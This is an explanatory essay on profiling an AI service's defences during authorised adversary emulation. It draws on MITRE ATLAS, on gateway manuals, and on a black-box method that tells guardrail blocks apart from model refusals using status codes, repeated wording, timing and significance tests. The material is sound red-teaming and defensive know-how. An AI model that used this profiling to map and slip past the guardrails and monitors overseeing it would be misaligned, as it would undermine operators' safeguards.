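# Reconnaissance of AI system defences in adversarial emulation against production systems

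## What it means to profile an AI system's defences

Profiling an AI system's defences means finding out which components can stop or report a request, and how each behaves, before attacking the system or seriously testing it. It is a form of reconnaissance, the stage in which an attacker or tester gathers information about a target to plan the next steps. The target is usually a production system, meaning a deployed service with real users, such as a company's customer assistant.

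Operators of such services seldom rely on the language model alone to reject bad requests. Many add a guardrail, a separate component that inspects inputs or outputs and can block them. They also write standing instructions for the model, limit the systems it can reach, and keep logs. Users see all of this as one chat window. A tester who doesn't know which component produced a reply can't tell what the test has measured, so most of the work of profiling is identifying that component.

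### Adversary emulation

Adversary emulation is an authorised test that follows the stages and methods a real attacker would use. The term comes from network security, particularly from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour. Its two main levels are tactics, which are the goals an attacker has during an attack, and techniques, which are the means of reaching them. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) traces the catalogue to exercises that MITRE ran from 2010 in a closely monitored part of its own corporate network, where one team imitated known intruders and another tried to spot them. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By 2026, the edition for company networks had 227 techniques under 15 tactics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

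Strom and colleagues define emulation narrowly, as an exercise in which the tester uses intelligence about specific adversaries to behave as they do, so that the organisation can check whether it would detect or stop them at each point. They reserve "red teaming" for an exercise with an adversarial mindset but no such intelligence, in which the team tries to reach an objective unnoticed. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, instead treat emulation as one of several forms of red teaming, so in their usage a red team may well carry out an emulation.

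MITRE's *Adversary Emulation Plans* give some idea of how closely a tester can follow a real attacker. For the plan on APT3, a hacking group, MITRE's staff wanted operators to keep to the group's known behaviour but have some latitude in how they carried it out. Published threat reports describe malware and the initial break-in in detail, but few describe how attackers chain one technique to the next, so the staff filled the gaps from general red-teaming experience. Because an emulation is partly a reconstruction, a client should ask which parts were reconstructed.

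In a benchmark run, the evaluator sends a model a fixed set of prompts and scores the answers to get a figure that can be compared with other models' figures. The result of one prompt does not affect the next. A vulnerability scan works on a live system but also follows a list. According to MITRE, it typically checks whether a target's configuration, such as its software and version, potentially matches what a known exploit needs. In an emulation, each result changes the next step, which is why emulation includes reconnaissance and why its outcome is harder to repeat and compare than a benchmark score. ATT&CK does not remove this difficulty, since Strom and colleagues warn against using it as a checklist and call coverage of every technique unrealistic.

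A second difference, which matters more for AI, is that evaluators commonly benchmark the model without the system around it. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teamers have inherited this habit, concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting how those flaws show up in production, where the model is part of a larger system. Their complaint seems fair, because a guardrail may block a request that the bare model would have answered, and a connected tool may expose data that the bare model never had. A model's score can therefore overstate or understate the deployed service's risk.

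MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attacks on AI-enabled systems. MITRE (2023) describes it as modelled on ATT&CK, complementary to it, and suited to threat assessment and internal red teaming. Emulation material for ATLAS is recent. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that the initial scenarios included prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read) against organisations' chatbots, with code planned for public release. The contributors they thank include Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and two other banks.

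### One request through the defensive stack

The defensive stack is every layer that can stop or report a request. In an invented example, a retail bank runs a support assistant in its app and on its website. The assistant answers questions about accounts, looks up transactions, freezes cards and opens complaints. The bank rents the language model from one company and the guardrail from another. A customer asks the assistant why the bank held her transfer last week, and what would make it hold the next one. This is an ordinary question from an annoyed customer, but a fraudster would also like to know the answer.

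The request first reaches the *account controls*, which check that the user has logged in and hasn't used up her message allowance. Anyone without an account is blocked here.

The message next reaches the *input guardrail*. In this bank it is a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories such as fraud, abuse, or attempts to override the assistant's instructions. It scores the message in each category. If a score passes the bank's threshold, the guardrail blocks the message, which means that the language model never receives it and the service returns a fixed sentence instead.

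If the message passes, the service adds it to the *system instructions*, a text by the bank's developers that precedes every conversation. In it, the developers tell the model to be courteous, discuss only banking, and keep the bank's fraud rules out of its answers.

The *model* then processes the instructions and the question together. It may decline because of the bank's instructions, or because its developer trained it to turn down some requests whatever the bank has written. Either way, the result is a model refusal.

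If the model doesn't decline, it has to call the bank's payments system to find out about the transfer. The *tool permissions* let the assistant read the customer's own transactions but not the fraud team's notes on them. When a call fails for lack of permission, the model receives an error and has to write to the customer about it, often with an apology.

The draft reply goes to the *output guardrail*, which checks it for information that should not leave the bank, such as other people's account numbers or the amounts that trigger fraud checks. If the guardrail finds any, the service discards the draft and sends a fixed sentence instead.

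*Monitoring* comes last and takes longest. The service logs the exchange, and a separate program looks for patterns across many exchanges, such as twenty questions about held transfers from one account in an hour. An analyst may suspend that account the next morning, even though nothing in the reply would have warned the customer.

Some other operators use one product for both input and output, and some have no guardrail, so a tester can't assume that a system has the bank's arrangement or any other.

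### "I can't help with that"

Suppose the customer receives only the reply "I can't help with that." The bank chose this wording for its guardrail because it matches the assistant's tone, and the model happens to use much the same words when it declines. The customer can't tell from the text whether the reply came from the input guardrail, the model, or the output guardrail.

The three cases have little in common inside the system. When the input guardrail blocks a question, the model never receives it, so the exchange contains no information about the model. The sensible next step is to test which subjects trigger the guardrail and how many harmless questions it also blocks. A refusal from the model shows that the message passed the input guardrail. The tester will then want to know whether the bank's instructions or the developer's training caused the refusal, because the bank can rewrite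 its instructions in an afternoon but can't retrain a rented model.

A block on the output is the most worrying of the three for the bank, because the model answered and only the last check kept the answer from the customer. Any tool calls the model made while answering have already happened. If one of them froze a card or opened a complaint, withholding the text does not undo it. The tester therefore next checks what actions the assistant took before the block. A tester who mistakes this case for a model refusal will probably never look at them.

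Mistaking a guardrail's refusals for the model's own can spoil a whole report. For example, a tester might send a bank's AI system forty questions about fraud controls, get forty refusals, and report that the model is robust. If the input guardrail produced all forty, the tester has no evidence about the model. The bank discovers the mistake when it changes guardrail suppliers, or when the guardrail goes down and the service passes messages straight to the model.

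*Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) reports that researchers who emulate attackers against production systems often struggle to tell whether a guardrail blocked a request or the model rejected it, and that the answer materially affects which technique they choose next.

### Levels of access

How much of this a tester can determine depends on access. A tester with black-box access can send requests and see responses, but knows nothing about the internals. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) equates black-box access with access through the inference API, the interface other software uses to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. At the other extreme, MITRE defines full access, also called white-box access, as complete knowledge of the model's architecture, its parameters and the classes it can output.

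Partial access is everything in between. The bank might give the tester the system instructions, the name of the guardrail supplier, or a test account with a log that shows the guardrail's verdict on each message. That log alone would show which of the forty refusals above came from the guardrail.

Even a little knowledge of how a system's parts connect can explain behaviour that is otherwise ambiguous. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) studies how much of a system's refusing its guardrail does, using behaviour alone and without opening up any guardrail. Two text-only guardrails in the study failed to react to images, which could have meant that they never received the images or that they received them and did not act on them. The researchers knew the images had never arrived, because they were running the guardrails themselves and their own test software dropped the image before calling the guardrail.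 The paper makes no such claim about a supplier's guardrail that the operator cannot inspect, or about a system that first extracts the text from images and passes it on, where the same lack of reaction would be ambiguous.

MITRE's two definitions describe access to a model, but a defensive stack has several other layers, and someone can have full access to one layer and none to the next. The bank's own engineers wrote the system instructions and can read the guardrail's log, but they rent the model, so their access to it is black-box, the same as a stranger's. Describing access layer by layer in a test plan is therefore better than labelling the whole test "black-box" or "white-box".

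### Where profiling falls in ATLAS

Three of the tactics in ATLAS bear on profiling. MITRE links two of them to counterparts in ATT&CK.

| ATLAS tactic | What the adversary is trying to do | Place in the ATLAS matrix | ATT&CK counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information about the AI system for planning future operations | 1 | Reconnaissance (TA0043) |
| AI Model Access | Gain some level of access to an AI model | 4 | None |
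| Discovery | Figure out the AI environment | 10 | Discovery (TA0007) |

Reconnaissance in ATLAS can be active or passive, and it covers things like an organisation's AI capabilities and research. Discovery covers what an adversary learns about the system and internal network, including what they can control and what surrounds their entry point. AI Model Access ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals to access to the physical place where its data originates, and MITRE explicitly includes indirect access through a product or service that uses AI. This tactic is unique to ATLAS and has no counterpart among the fifteen tactics MITRE lists in ATT&CK for company networks. The closest is Initial Access, which means getting into the network, and ATLAS has its own version as a separate tactic.

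In an ordinary network attack, an attacker may study a company's defences both before and after breaking in. ATT&CK classes learning from outside which firewalls and content filters the company has deployed as Reconnaissance, while listing the security software on a machine from within is Discovery, which MITRE describes as a "post-compromise" activity.

The bank's assistant has no such line between outside and inside. A tester opens an account as any customer would and sends probes, which are messages meant to learn about the system rather than to get an answer. Probing is Reconnaissance because its purpose is planning, and AI Model Access because it uses the model through the bank's product. It may also reveal details such as the assistant's instructions, tools and filters. These resemble what an intruder looks for after getting in, and MITRE files the discovery of an AI agent's configuration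 under Discovery. The tester learns about the defences by using the service, without breaking in, and the defences act on the tester's messages the whole time.

The label on a finding matters mostly for bookkeeping, but the overlap has practical consequences. A network tester can do a good deal of reconnaissance without touching the target, whereas someone profiling a chat service soon runs out of things to read and has to send messages to a system that real customers are using. The tester therefore needs authorisation that covers the probing itself before sending the first message. The operator can also see all of the probing, and MITRE notes that an adversary with black-box access may be working through an interface that the victim is monitoring.

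### The questions a profile tries to answer

The tester first tries to find out whether the bank's assistant has a guardrail at all. If it doesn't, every refusal the customer sees comes from the model, except for an apology after a failed tool call, so refusals are much less ambiguous. If it does, the tester tries to identify the guardrail, because a known product may have public documentation and perhaps a copy to study away from the live service. Knowing the product does not reveal how the bank configured it, so the tester also needs to find out which subjects the guardrail blocks and whether it checks inputs, outputs or both.

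The tester also profiles the model behind the guardrail. When the guardrail misses something, the model's own tendency to refuse is still a defence, and other services that use the same model may share its weaknesses. Finally, the tester wants to know how activity is monitored afterwards, including who reads the logs, what pattern raises an alarm, and how long it takes before someone closes the account. This monitoring doesn't change the replies, so a tester with black-box access may learn of it only when the account stops working.

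## What public sources reveal before the first query

Before sending the bank's assistant any messages, a tester reads what the bank and its suppliers have already made public. This takes little effort, and the bank mostly can't see it happening. Public sources reveal some layers of the defensive stack far better than others. A file exposed by accident may contain the assistant's full system instructions, but the way the bank's analysts review their logs is unlikely to appear in any public source.

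MITRE ATLAS (2026) classes this reading of public sources under a handful of techniques. They cover an organisation's use of AI in general, so a tester who wants to know about defences has to pick out the relevant information.

### Where a tester looks

The bank probably publishes no research papers about its assistant, but the companies that supply its model and its guardrail may. MITRE observes that many papers at the leading AI venues come from commercial laboratories and that they often describe a method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The tester might learn from a paper by the guardrail supplier which categories the classifier sorts text into and how often it wrongly flagged harmless text. Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, are more current, and the tester can search for them by company employees' names. MITRE has a separate technique for looking up published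 weaknesses of a type of model, which is useful once the tester knows what type the bank rents.

Engineering blogs tend to be more practical. MITRE expects them to name the technologies and frameworks behind a system and possibly to describe how other software connects to it. A post by the bank's developers about launching the assistant might name the guardrail supplier or mention that they check replies as well as questions. Product pages and partnership announcements on the bank's website may reveal the same details. A job advertisement for someone to maintain a named guardrail product would be good evidence that the bank has it.

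App stores provide less information. MITRE suggests searching them for apps with AI components and then looking for public files connected with those apps, which makes most sense when the model runs on the phone. The bank's model runs on another company's servers, so the store listing would show that the assistant exists but little about its defences.

Public code can reveal more about the defences. In April 2026 MITRE added a technique for searching code repositories, where an organisation's developers may disclose the models, agents and tools they commonly use, and sometimes accidentally publish credentials. On the same day it added another technique for the configuration files of AI agents, which are models that can use tools to act. These files can include the agent's instructions, tools, data connections, workflows and deployment settings. For the bank's assistant, such a file could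 expose the system instructions and tool permissions. The tester would then know which subjects the developers had told the model to avoid without having to provoke a refusal.

MITRE does not list guardrail rules among the contents of these files, but some products keep them in a file. One is API7's AISIX, a gateway that passes an application's requests to a model and can apply checks on the way. In the open-source edition, operators declare their guardrails in a resources file. The sample entry in API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* includes the side of the exchange to check and the exact phrase to block. If an employee copied a file like that to a public repository, anyone could read the rule.

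The target may notice some of this activity. MITRE points out that some files require registration, and that an organisation hosting files on its own servers can learn something about who downloaded them. Finding a password in public code does not legally authorise the tester to use it, so the agreement with the bank should specify in advance what the tester does with any password found this way.

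### Maturity grades

Since September 2025, MITRE has graded each technique by the evidence that it works or that someone has used it:

- *Feasible* means that researchers have shown the technique to work in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- *Realized* means that a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

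The ATLAS website now has a filter for these grades, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise between emerging and mature threats. In the July 2026 release, the techniques for reading public sources have these grades:

| ATLAS technique | Name | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0000 | Search Open Technical Databases | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0000.000 | Journals and Conference Proceedings | Feasible |
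| AML.T0000.001 | Pre-Print Repositories | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0000.002 | Technical Blogs | Feasible |
| AML.T0001 | Search Open AI Vulnerability Analysis | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0002 | Acquire Public AI Artifacts | Realized |
| AML.T0002.000 | Datasets | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0002.001 | Models | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0002.002 | AI Agent Configuration | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0003 | Search Victim-Owned Websites | Demonstrated |
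| AML.T0004 | Search Application Repositories | Demonstrated |
| AML.T0095.000 | Code Repositories | Demonstrated |

Only one technique in the table, acquiring public AI artifacts, has the top grade, and none of its three narrower forms does. Companies rarely find out that an intruder studied their blogs, so incident reports are a poor record of how often it happens. The lower grades therefore don't show that attackers seldom read public sources, and MITRE's grade of Feasible for blogs is no reason for a tester to skip them.

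The grades matter more to a team that wants to emulate a known adversary strictly. Such a team has little recorded behaviour to copy at this stage and will have to reconstruct most of the adversary's actions, as MITRE's staff did for parts of the APT3 plan. A plan that relies on a grade should give the ATLAS release number, because ATLAS is now released monthly and the grade may change.

### The missing technique for guardrails

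The July 2026 release has no technique for discovering whether a system has a guardrail, or which one. Several entries come near it.

Discover AI Model Family (AML.T0014), graded Feasible, covers working out a model's general type from documentation or from its responses. Discover LLM System Information (AML.T0069) covers the model's instructions, and Discover AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0084) covers an agent's tools and services. Both are graded Demonstrated. A subdivision of AML.T0069 mentions guardrails, but only as something an attacker hopes to get past after reading the instructions. Cloud Service Discovery (AML.T0075), graded Realized, includes security and logging services, but MITRE describes an adversary listing these after gaining access to the system, which a customer of the bank has not done.

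Active Scanning (AML.T0006), also graded Realized, covers any direct probing of a victim's system to gather information for targeting, so a tester could use it to classify probes sent to find a guardrail. The match is loose, because MITRE's examples are open network ports, public chat agents and mailboxes that an AI agent answers.

MITRE ATLAS lists guardrails as a mitigation (AML.M0020). The description, which MITRE revised in July 2026, covers checks on prompts, retrieved documents, replies and agents' actions. Defenders can find advice there on installing a guardrail, but no ATLAS entry describes an attacker studying one. ATT&CK does cover attackers studying firewalls and content filters. As a result of the gap in ATLAS, two testers who identify the same guardrail may record it under different numbers, and a company that builds its test plan from the ATLAS techniques may never think to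 look for one.

### How manuals describe a block

Once the tester has a product name, the supplier's manual may show how the product responds when it blocks a request. API7's gateway, for example, can check requests against a guardrail's rules and reject any that match without contacting the model. In API7's example, the sender receives HTTP error code 422 and a short message saying that a content policy blocked the request.

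When the same gateway blocks a tool call, it instead returns status 200, which normally signals success, and marks the result inside the response as an error, according to API7. The error text includes the name of the guardrail that blocked the call. Operators choose these names, and a descriptive one would reveal the rule's purpose.

Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* documents a gateway that reports blocked requests differently to people and AI agents. When a guardrail blocks a request from a person in a chat client, the gateway returns a message written by the operator as though it were the model's reply. If the reply is streamed, or sent piece by piece, the gateway sends the message in the stream's normal format and closes the stream as usual. An AI agent making the same request instead receives status 403 and an error code indicating that a guardrail intervened. If the block occurs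 partway through a streamed reply, however, it is too late to send an error, so the agent also receives the operator's message.

The invented bank's "I can't help with that" is therefore a realistic arrangement.

Other suppliers make blocks easier to recognise. Cloudflare's documented gateway error shows whether the problem was in the prompt or the model's response, which would distinguish the bank's input guardrail from its output guardrail. The reason for this openness, as WSO2's *Guardrail Error Response* explains, is that an application needs a clear report of a block to react and recover. Without one, it might treat the block as an answer and continue a task it should have stopped.

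The gateway returns these errors to the software that called it, which for the bank's assistant is probably the bank's own server. That server may replace a 422 with a polite sentence before replying to the customer's phone. A tester using the app could therefore never see the documented code, even if the gateway is the product described in the manual.

### Defaults, settings and old pages

A manual describes what a product can do and how it behaves by default, but the customer chooses many of the settings actually in use. API7's gateway blocks by default, for example, though the operator can switch a guardrail to a monitoring mode that lets everything through unchanged and records what it would have blocked. API7 recommends starting in this mode when a rule still needs checking against real traffic. If a bank followed this advice, its guardrail would be working but would block nothing, so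 an outside tester would see no sign of it.

The operator also chooses which traffic a guardrail covers. API7's customers can attach one to a whole environment, a particular model, a team or a single access key. An account that the bank creates for the tester might therefore fall under different guardrails from an ordinary customer's account. Unless the tester asks about this before the test starts, the results may come from a setup that no customer uses. Operators can also choose whether an input check covers the whole conversation or only the latest turn. Cloudflare's customers choose, for each category, whether the gateway blocks, flags or ignores a match.

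Some settings affect how and when a gateway blocks. In Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway, the operator can set the status code for a block, but the gateway can't apply that code once a streamed reply has begun, so the block appears only as a message in the body of the reply. By default, APISIX also blocks any reply it can't scan. Redpanda's gateway rejects a request when it can't complete the check, although with a different status, 502, and only for some model providers. A tester could therefore mistake a failed check for a judgement about content.

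Public sources can also be out of date. According to one page of API7's documentation, a guardrail attached to nothing applies to the entire environment, but according to the page for version 1.11.0, such a guardrail inspects no traffic. The two pages presumably describe different versions of the product. A tester who found only one of them and did not know which version the bank runs could be wrong about whether a guardrail is active.

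A configuration file from the bank's own developers is better evidence than a supplier's manual, because it records their actual choices. It still may not match the live system. Redpanda notes that a disabled guardrail keeps its configuration, so a file could describe in detail a guardrail that is turned off. The developers may also have written the file for a trial and changed the settings before launch.

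### System cards

A system card describes how a developer tested a model, what risks it found and what safeguards it applied. The card relevant to the bank's assistant would come from the company that rents out the model. A tester would read it to learn about two defences the bank did not build: the model's training to decline certain requests and any filters the developer runs on its own servers. Those filters, if they exist, are outside the bank's control and may block a request that the bank's own guardrail lets through.

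The value of a card depends on what the developer tested. A refusal rate measured in the developer's own chat application can't be assumed to hold at the bank, which uses different instructions and puts its own guardrail in front of the model. If the developer's filters were running during the test, the rate may count filter blocks as well as model refusals, and a reader can separate the two only if the developer also reports results with the filters off. A rate for the bare model is a better starting point, though the bank's instructions could raise or lower it.

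If a model card doesn't mention a safeguard, a reader can't tell whether the developer lacks it or has chosen not to disclose it. Developers have good reason not to publish a filter's detailed rules or the threshold at which it blocks, since an attacker would want both. The card also dates from the model's release, and the developer can change the filters afterwards without retraining the model.

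### The dispute over publishing safeguards

The first mitigation in MITRE ATLAS (AML.M0000) is to limit the release of technical information about the AI behind a product, because adversaries can use it to choose targets and tailor attacks. MITRE suggests that organisations consider withholding even researchers' names and department structures if a reader could infer technical details from them. A second mitigation (AML.M0001) extends the advice to data, algorithms and models that resemble those in use. Neither entry includes an estimate of how much harder an attack becomes without this information.

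The argument for publishing is that people who rely on a safeguard need to know its limits. API7 warns customers that its guardrails do not cover every route or request field, and refers them to a table of what the checks cover. The table would help an attacker, but without it a bank might switch the guardrail on and believe that it inspected everything. Withholding the table would probably not delay a determined attacker for long, since anyone can install the open-source edition and experiment. In this case I expect customers to gain more than attackers do.

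Test results are harder to publish safely. MITRE notes that the detail that makes a research paper reproducible also lets adversaries use the method. Suppose a guardrail supplier announces that its product stopped 95 per cent of attacks in its own tests. An outside researcher can't judge the figure without knowing what the attacks were, but publishing them would show attackers what the supplier had thought of. The supplier could instead show the tests to an independent examiner in confidence, which would protect the details but require everyone else to trust the examiner.

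Much of the disagreement shrinks when the facts are considered separately. MITRE's advice concerns an organisation's choice of components, and the bank's customers rarely need to know who supplies its guardrail. They have more reason to know how often the guardrail blocks harmless questions and how to reach a person when it does. The bank could keep the supplier's name out of its press releases and still publish that error rate. The customer asking about her held transfer would find the rate more useful than the name, and a fraudster would learn very little from it.

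## Detecting a guardrail from outside

To find out whether the bank's guardrail is running today, a tester has to send probes, because the tester can't tell this from a supplier's manual. The tester compares replies to ordinary messages with replies to messages that a guardrail would probably block. Hackett and Garraghan turned this comparison into a procedure and measured how well it works. They call the procedure the first black-box method of its kind.

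The tester first sends benign prompts to establish how the service normally behaves, then sends malicious ones. The tester records the HTTP details, wording and timing of every reply, and uses statistical tests to compare the two groups. Any differences form a block signature, the combination of visible signs that accompanies a guardrail's block in that system. Hackett and Garraghan call this a fingerprint. A full run takes 40 prompts: ten benign ones and ten each for prompt injection, toxicity and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model set aside its safety training.

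### Choosing the probes

The study's benign prompts vary in subject and style, and should trigger neither a guardrail nor a model refusal. Each malicious set should trigger the matching kind of guardrail without causing unnecessary model refusals. Avoiding these refusals is hard, and if the model refuses most of the malicious prompts, its replies to them will differ from its replies to the benign prompts even when no guardrail exists.

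A poorly chosen baseline can also mislead a tester. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, put a guardrail around a model that analyses security alerts. Besides checking for attacks, their guardrail refuses off-topic messages such as jokes and questions about the weather, so it would also refuse a baseline of general small talk. Benign and malicious prompts would then get similar replies, and the tester might conclude that the system had no guardrail.

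The bank's assistant poses the same problem because its instructions limit it to banking. A sensible baseline there is a set of real customer questions, such as those about card fees or how to change an address. The malicious prompts should also match the benign ones in length and form as closely as possible, since a long prompt may take longer to answer regardless of its content.

### HTTP signals

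A reply over HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic, has a numerical status code, headers with technical details, and a body. A block may change any of them. API7's gateway, for example, returns the code 422 when it blocks a request. Operators can also choose the body of the reply. Cloudflare's *Example mitigation rules* includes a rule for a customer-support chatbot that blocks messages about violent crime and hate, and the service returns a short structured message with an error field that names a content policy. A model chatting with a customer would be very unlikely to produce that, so a few such replies would be strong evidence of a guardrail.

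Error codes can have causes other than a guardrail, such as an expired login, an exhausted message allowance or an overloaded server. These should affect benign and suspect probes about equally if the tester mixes the two kinds. If the tester sends the suspect probes last, they are the most likely to hit the allowance, and the resulting errors will look like content filtering.

The absence of an HTTP signal is weak evidence that there is no guardrail, since the bank's own server may have rewritten the error. A guardrail may also treat different kinds of traffic differently. API7's gateway applies only the input check to image and video generation, and it relays binary data in realtime sessions without checking the content. Its built-in filter for personal data can mask a match instead of blocking it, but it can't write the mask on routes that pass requests through in the provider's own format,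 so it forwards the text unchanged. A tester who finds no guardrail on one route therefore can't conclude that other routes lack one.

### Wording

Lexical signals are explicit statements that a policy blocked the message, and sentences that recur across replies. A model usually varies its phrasing when it composes each reply, so if eight different questions all produce the same sentence, down to the punctuation, the sentence probably comes from a stored template.

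A repeated refusal might not come from a guardrail. Some models decline in nearly the same words every time, and the bank's developers may have told the model exactly what sentence to use. Loose matching makes the two harder to tell apart, and *0%, 45%, or 99%* warns that a test based on similarity counts a model's own refusals as blocks. The paper counted a block only when the reply matched the guardrail's fixed text exactly. The researchers could do this because they ran the guardrail and knew the text, but an outsider has to infer the template from repetition.

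### Timing

A guardrail that blocks an input often responds sooner than the model would, because the model doesn't have to write an answer. Koutidis and colleagues measured an extreme case, a guardrail that makes one full language-model call to check the input and another to check the output. A blocked input needed one call and took about half a second, while a request that passed needed three calls and took roughly 10 to 15 seconds. The model without the guardrail took about 0.3 seconds on both harmless and adversarial inputs, but its task in that test was to give a very short verdict. They ran everything on one desktop-class machine with a locally hosted model, so the absolute times won't apply to a commercial service.

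Most of that 10 to 15 seconds came from how this particular guardrail works. A small classifier adds much less. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes one intended for production. At every load tested, 90 per cent of its calls finished within 100 milliseconds, though the slowest 1 per cent took longer than that once traffic reached 30 requests a second. A delay of a tenth of a second is easily lost in ordinary network variation, and averaging out that variation takes many repeated requests, which a rate limit may prevent. A tester facing a fast guardrail may therefore notice that an answer is missing, but is unlikely to notice the delay from the check itself.

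A quick refusal is an ambiguous sign of a guardrail, because an unguarded model also replies quickly when its refusal is short. Hackett and Garraghan found in their experiments that malicious prompts sometimes led an unprotected model to write shorter replies, which produced false positives in the timing data. They therefore treat timing as supporting evidence and rely mainly on HTTP and lexical signals.

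Testers also estimate the time per generated token (a word or part of a word), which can help them distinguish a model's refusal from a guardrail's block. Suppose a model needs 0.5 seconds to start and 0.02 seconds for each token. An answer of 200 tokens takes 4.5 seconds, or about 0.02 seconds per token. A refusal of ten tokens takes 0.7 seconds, or 0.07 seconds per token, because the starting time is spread over fewer tokens. A guardrail that returns ten stored tokens after 0.2 seconds takes 0.02 seconds per token. The refusal looks like a block if the tester considers only the total time, which fell in both cases, but the time per token rose only for the refusal. The distinction weakens if the guardrail is slower, and the tester usually has to estimate the number of tokens from the text.

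An output guardrail may not shorten the response time, because the check begins after the model has written its answer. The block arrives about when the answer would have, or slightly later, so a tester who looks only for unusually fast replies will miss the guardrail.

### Could the difference be chance?

With ten prompts in a group, some differences will arise by chance, so Hackett and Garraghan use two statistical tests to judge them. They use Fisher's exact test for categorical features, such as whether a reply had a certain status code, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for continuous ones, such as response time.

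Suppose a tester sends ten benign and ten suspect probes. Eight suspect probes and no benign ones produce the same template. Fisher's test supposes that the template has nothing to do with the kind of probe, so that any eight of the twenty replies were equally likely to be the ones containing it. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight replies out of twenty, and in only 45 of them do all eight fall in the suspect group. The probability is therefore

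p = C(10,8) / C(20,8) = 45 / 125,970 ≈ 0.0004,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. This is a one-sided value, meaning that it counts only results in which the template favours the suspect group. That suits the purpose, because a tester looking for a guardrail already expects the blocks to fall there.

If only three suspect probes produce the template, p is C(10,3) / C(20,3) = 120 / 1,140, or about 0.11. This is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05, so the tester would not report a guardrail, although one may have blocked those three messages. Four such replies would be just enough, with p at about 0.04.

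Some guardrails do block this rarely. In one setting tested in the paper *0%, 45%, or 99%*, a text guardrail blocked 28 to 30 per cent of attacks disguised by an encoding. Against a guardrail that blocks 30 per cent of suspect probes, ten probes have only about a 35 per cent chance of producing the four blocks needed. More probes help a great deal. Six blocks out of twenty suspect probes, against none out of twenty benign ones, give a p-value of about 0.01, and nine out of thirty against none out of thirty give about 0.001.

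The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the fraction of benign replies that have arrived by each time t with the fraction of suspect replies that have. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two fractions. If eight of ten suspect replies arrive within a second and all ten benign replies take at least ten seconds, the gap at two seconds is 0.8. Ten benign and ten suspect replies can arrive in 184,756 different orders, ignoring which reply is which within a group, and only 380 of these give a gap of 0.8 or more in either direction, so p is about 0.002. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the data, which is useful because response times often fall into two clusters when a guardrail blocks some requests and lets others through.

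Neither test identifies the cause of a difference. If an unguarded model had given brief refusals to the same eight probes, D would still be 0.8 and p would still be 0.002. A small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the tester still needs a reason to think that a guardrail, not the model, produced the pattern, such as a new status code or a structured error.

### Correcting for many tests

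A tester who examines only the template runs one test, but a reply has many features, including the status code, each header, the layout of the body, recurring phrases and a couple of time measurements. If the tester checks twenty independent features, each at a significance threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive when there is no guardrail is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 per cent.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Twenty tests then require p below 0.0025. The result with eight templates out of ten still passes easily. Seven would also pass, at about 0.0015, but six would not, at about 0.005. The stricter threshold makes infrequent blocking even harder to detect, as these calculations for ten suspect and ten benign probes show:

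| Share of suspect probes that the guardrail blocks | Chance of at least 4 blocks (enough for a single test) | Chance of at least 7 blocks (enough after correcting for 20 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 1% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 80% | over 99% | 88% |

Holm's version of the correction is somewhat less strict. It applies the full Bonferroni threshold only to the smallest p-value, then a looser one to each larger p-value in turn, and stops at the first that misses its threshold. *0%, 45%, or 99%* applied it to 54 comparisons in four groups, one for each question, and 24 comparisons remained significant.

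The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected proportion of false findings among all findings, instead of the chance of making even one. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests. With twenty features, a p-value of 0.006 in fourth place passes because its limit is 4 × 0.0025, or 0.01. It would fail under Bonferroni. The method seems reasonable for compiling a block signature, where one spurious feature among ten does little harm. Deciding whether a guardrail exists calls for more caution, since a single false finding could produce the wrong answer.

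Correction for multiple comparisons matters particularly for timing. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) uses timing from the operator's side to detect groups of accounts that someone runs together to copy a model. Among records of real users, control groups fell below p = 0.002 at 2.3 times the rate expected by chance. None remained significant after Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The records lacked timestamps for users' messages, so the researchers estimated when each request began, which may have added to the excess.

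Hackett and Garraghan report a separation between benign and malicious interactions at q < 0.001, where q conventionally means a p-value adjusted for the rate of false findings. That threshold is hard to reach with such small groups. In a single comparison of ten replies with ten, finding seven templates in one group and none in the other would miss it even before correction. If the reported figures come from comparisons of that size, the guardrails must have blocked nearly everything in at least one malicious set, and the study provides little evidence about guardrails that block a third of what they should.

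No correction protects against a service that changes during the test. *0%, 45%, or 99%* repeated some measurements on different days with the same configuration and found that the attack success rate changed by a median of 2 percentage points and by as much as 10. A tester who collects the baseline on Monday and sends the suspect probes on Thursday may measure the effect of an update instead of a guardrail.

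### From a difference to a block signature

Once a test has found differences between the groups, the tester checks whether their direction is consistent with blocking. More error codes or shorter generation times in the malicious group are consistent with it, but longer replies with a normal status are not, even if the difference is statistically significant. The features that pass this check form the signature, for example a normal status code, one particular sentence, and a reply time under half a second.

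The tester can then apply the signature to single replies. When the bank's assistant answers a later probe with "I can't help with that", the tester checks for the other signs. If they are present, the guardrail probably blocked the message. If the reply took as long as the model usually needs, the model probably refused. Counting both kinds of refusal over many replies also gives the guard share, the fraction that came from the guardrail.

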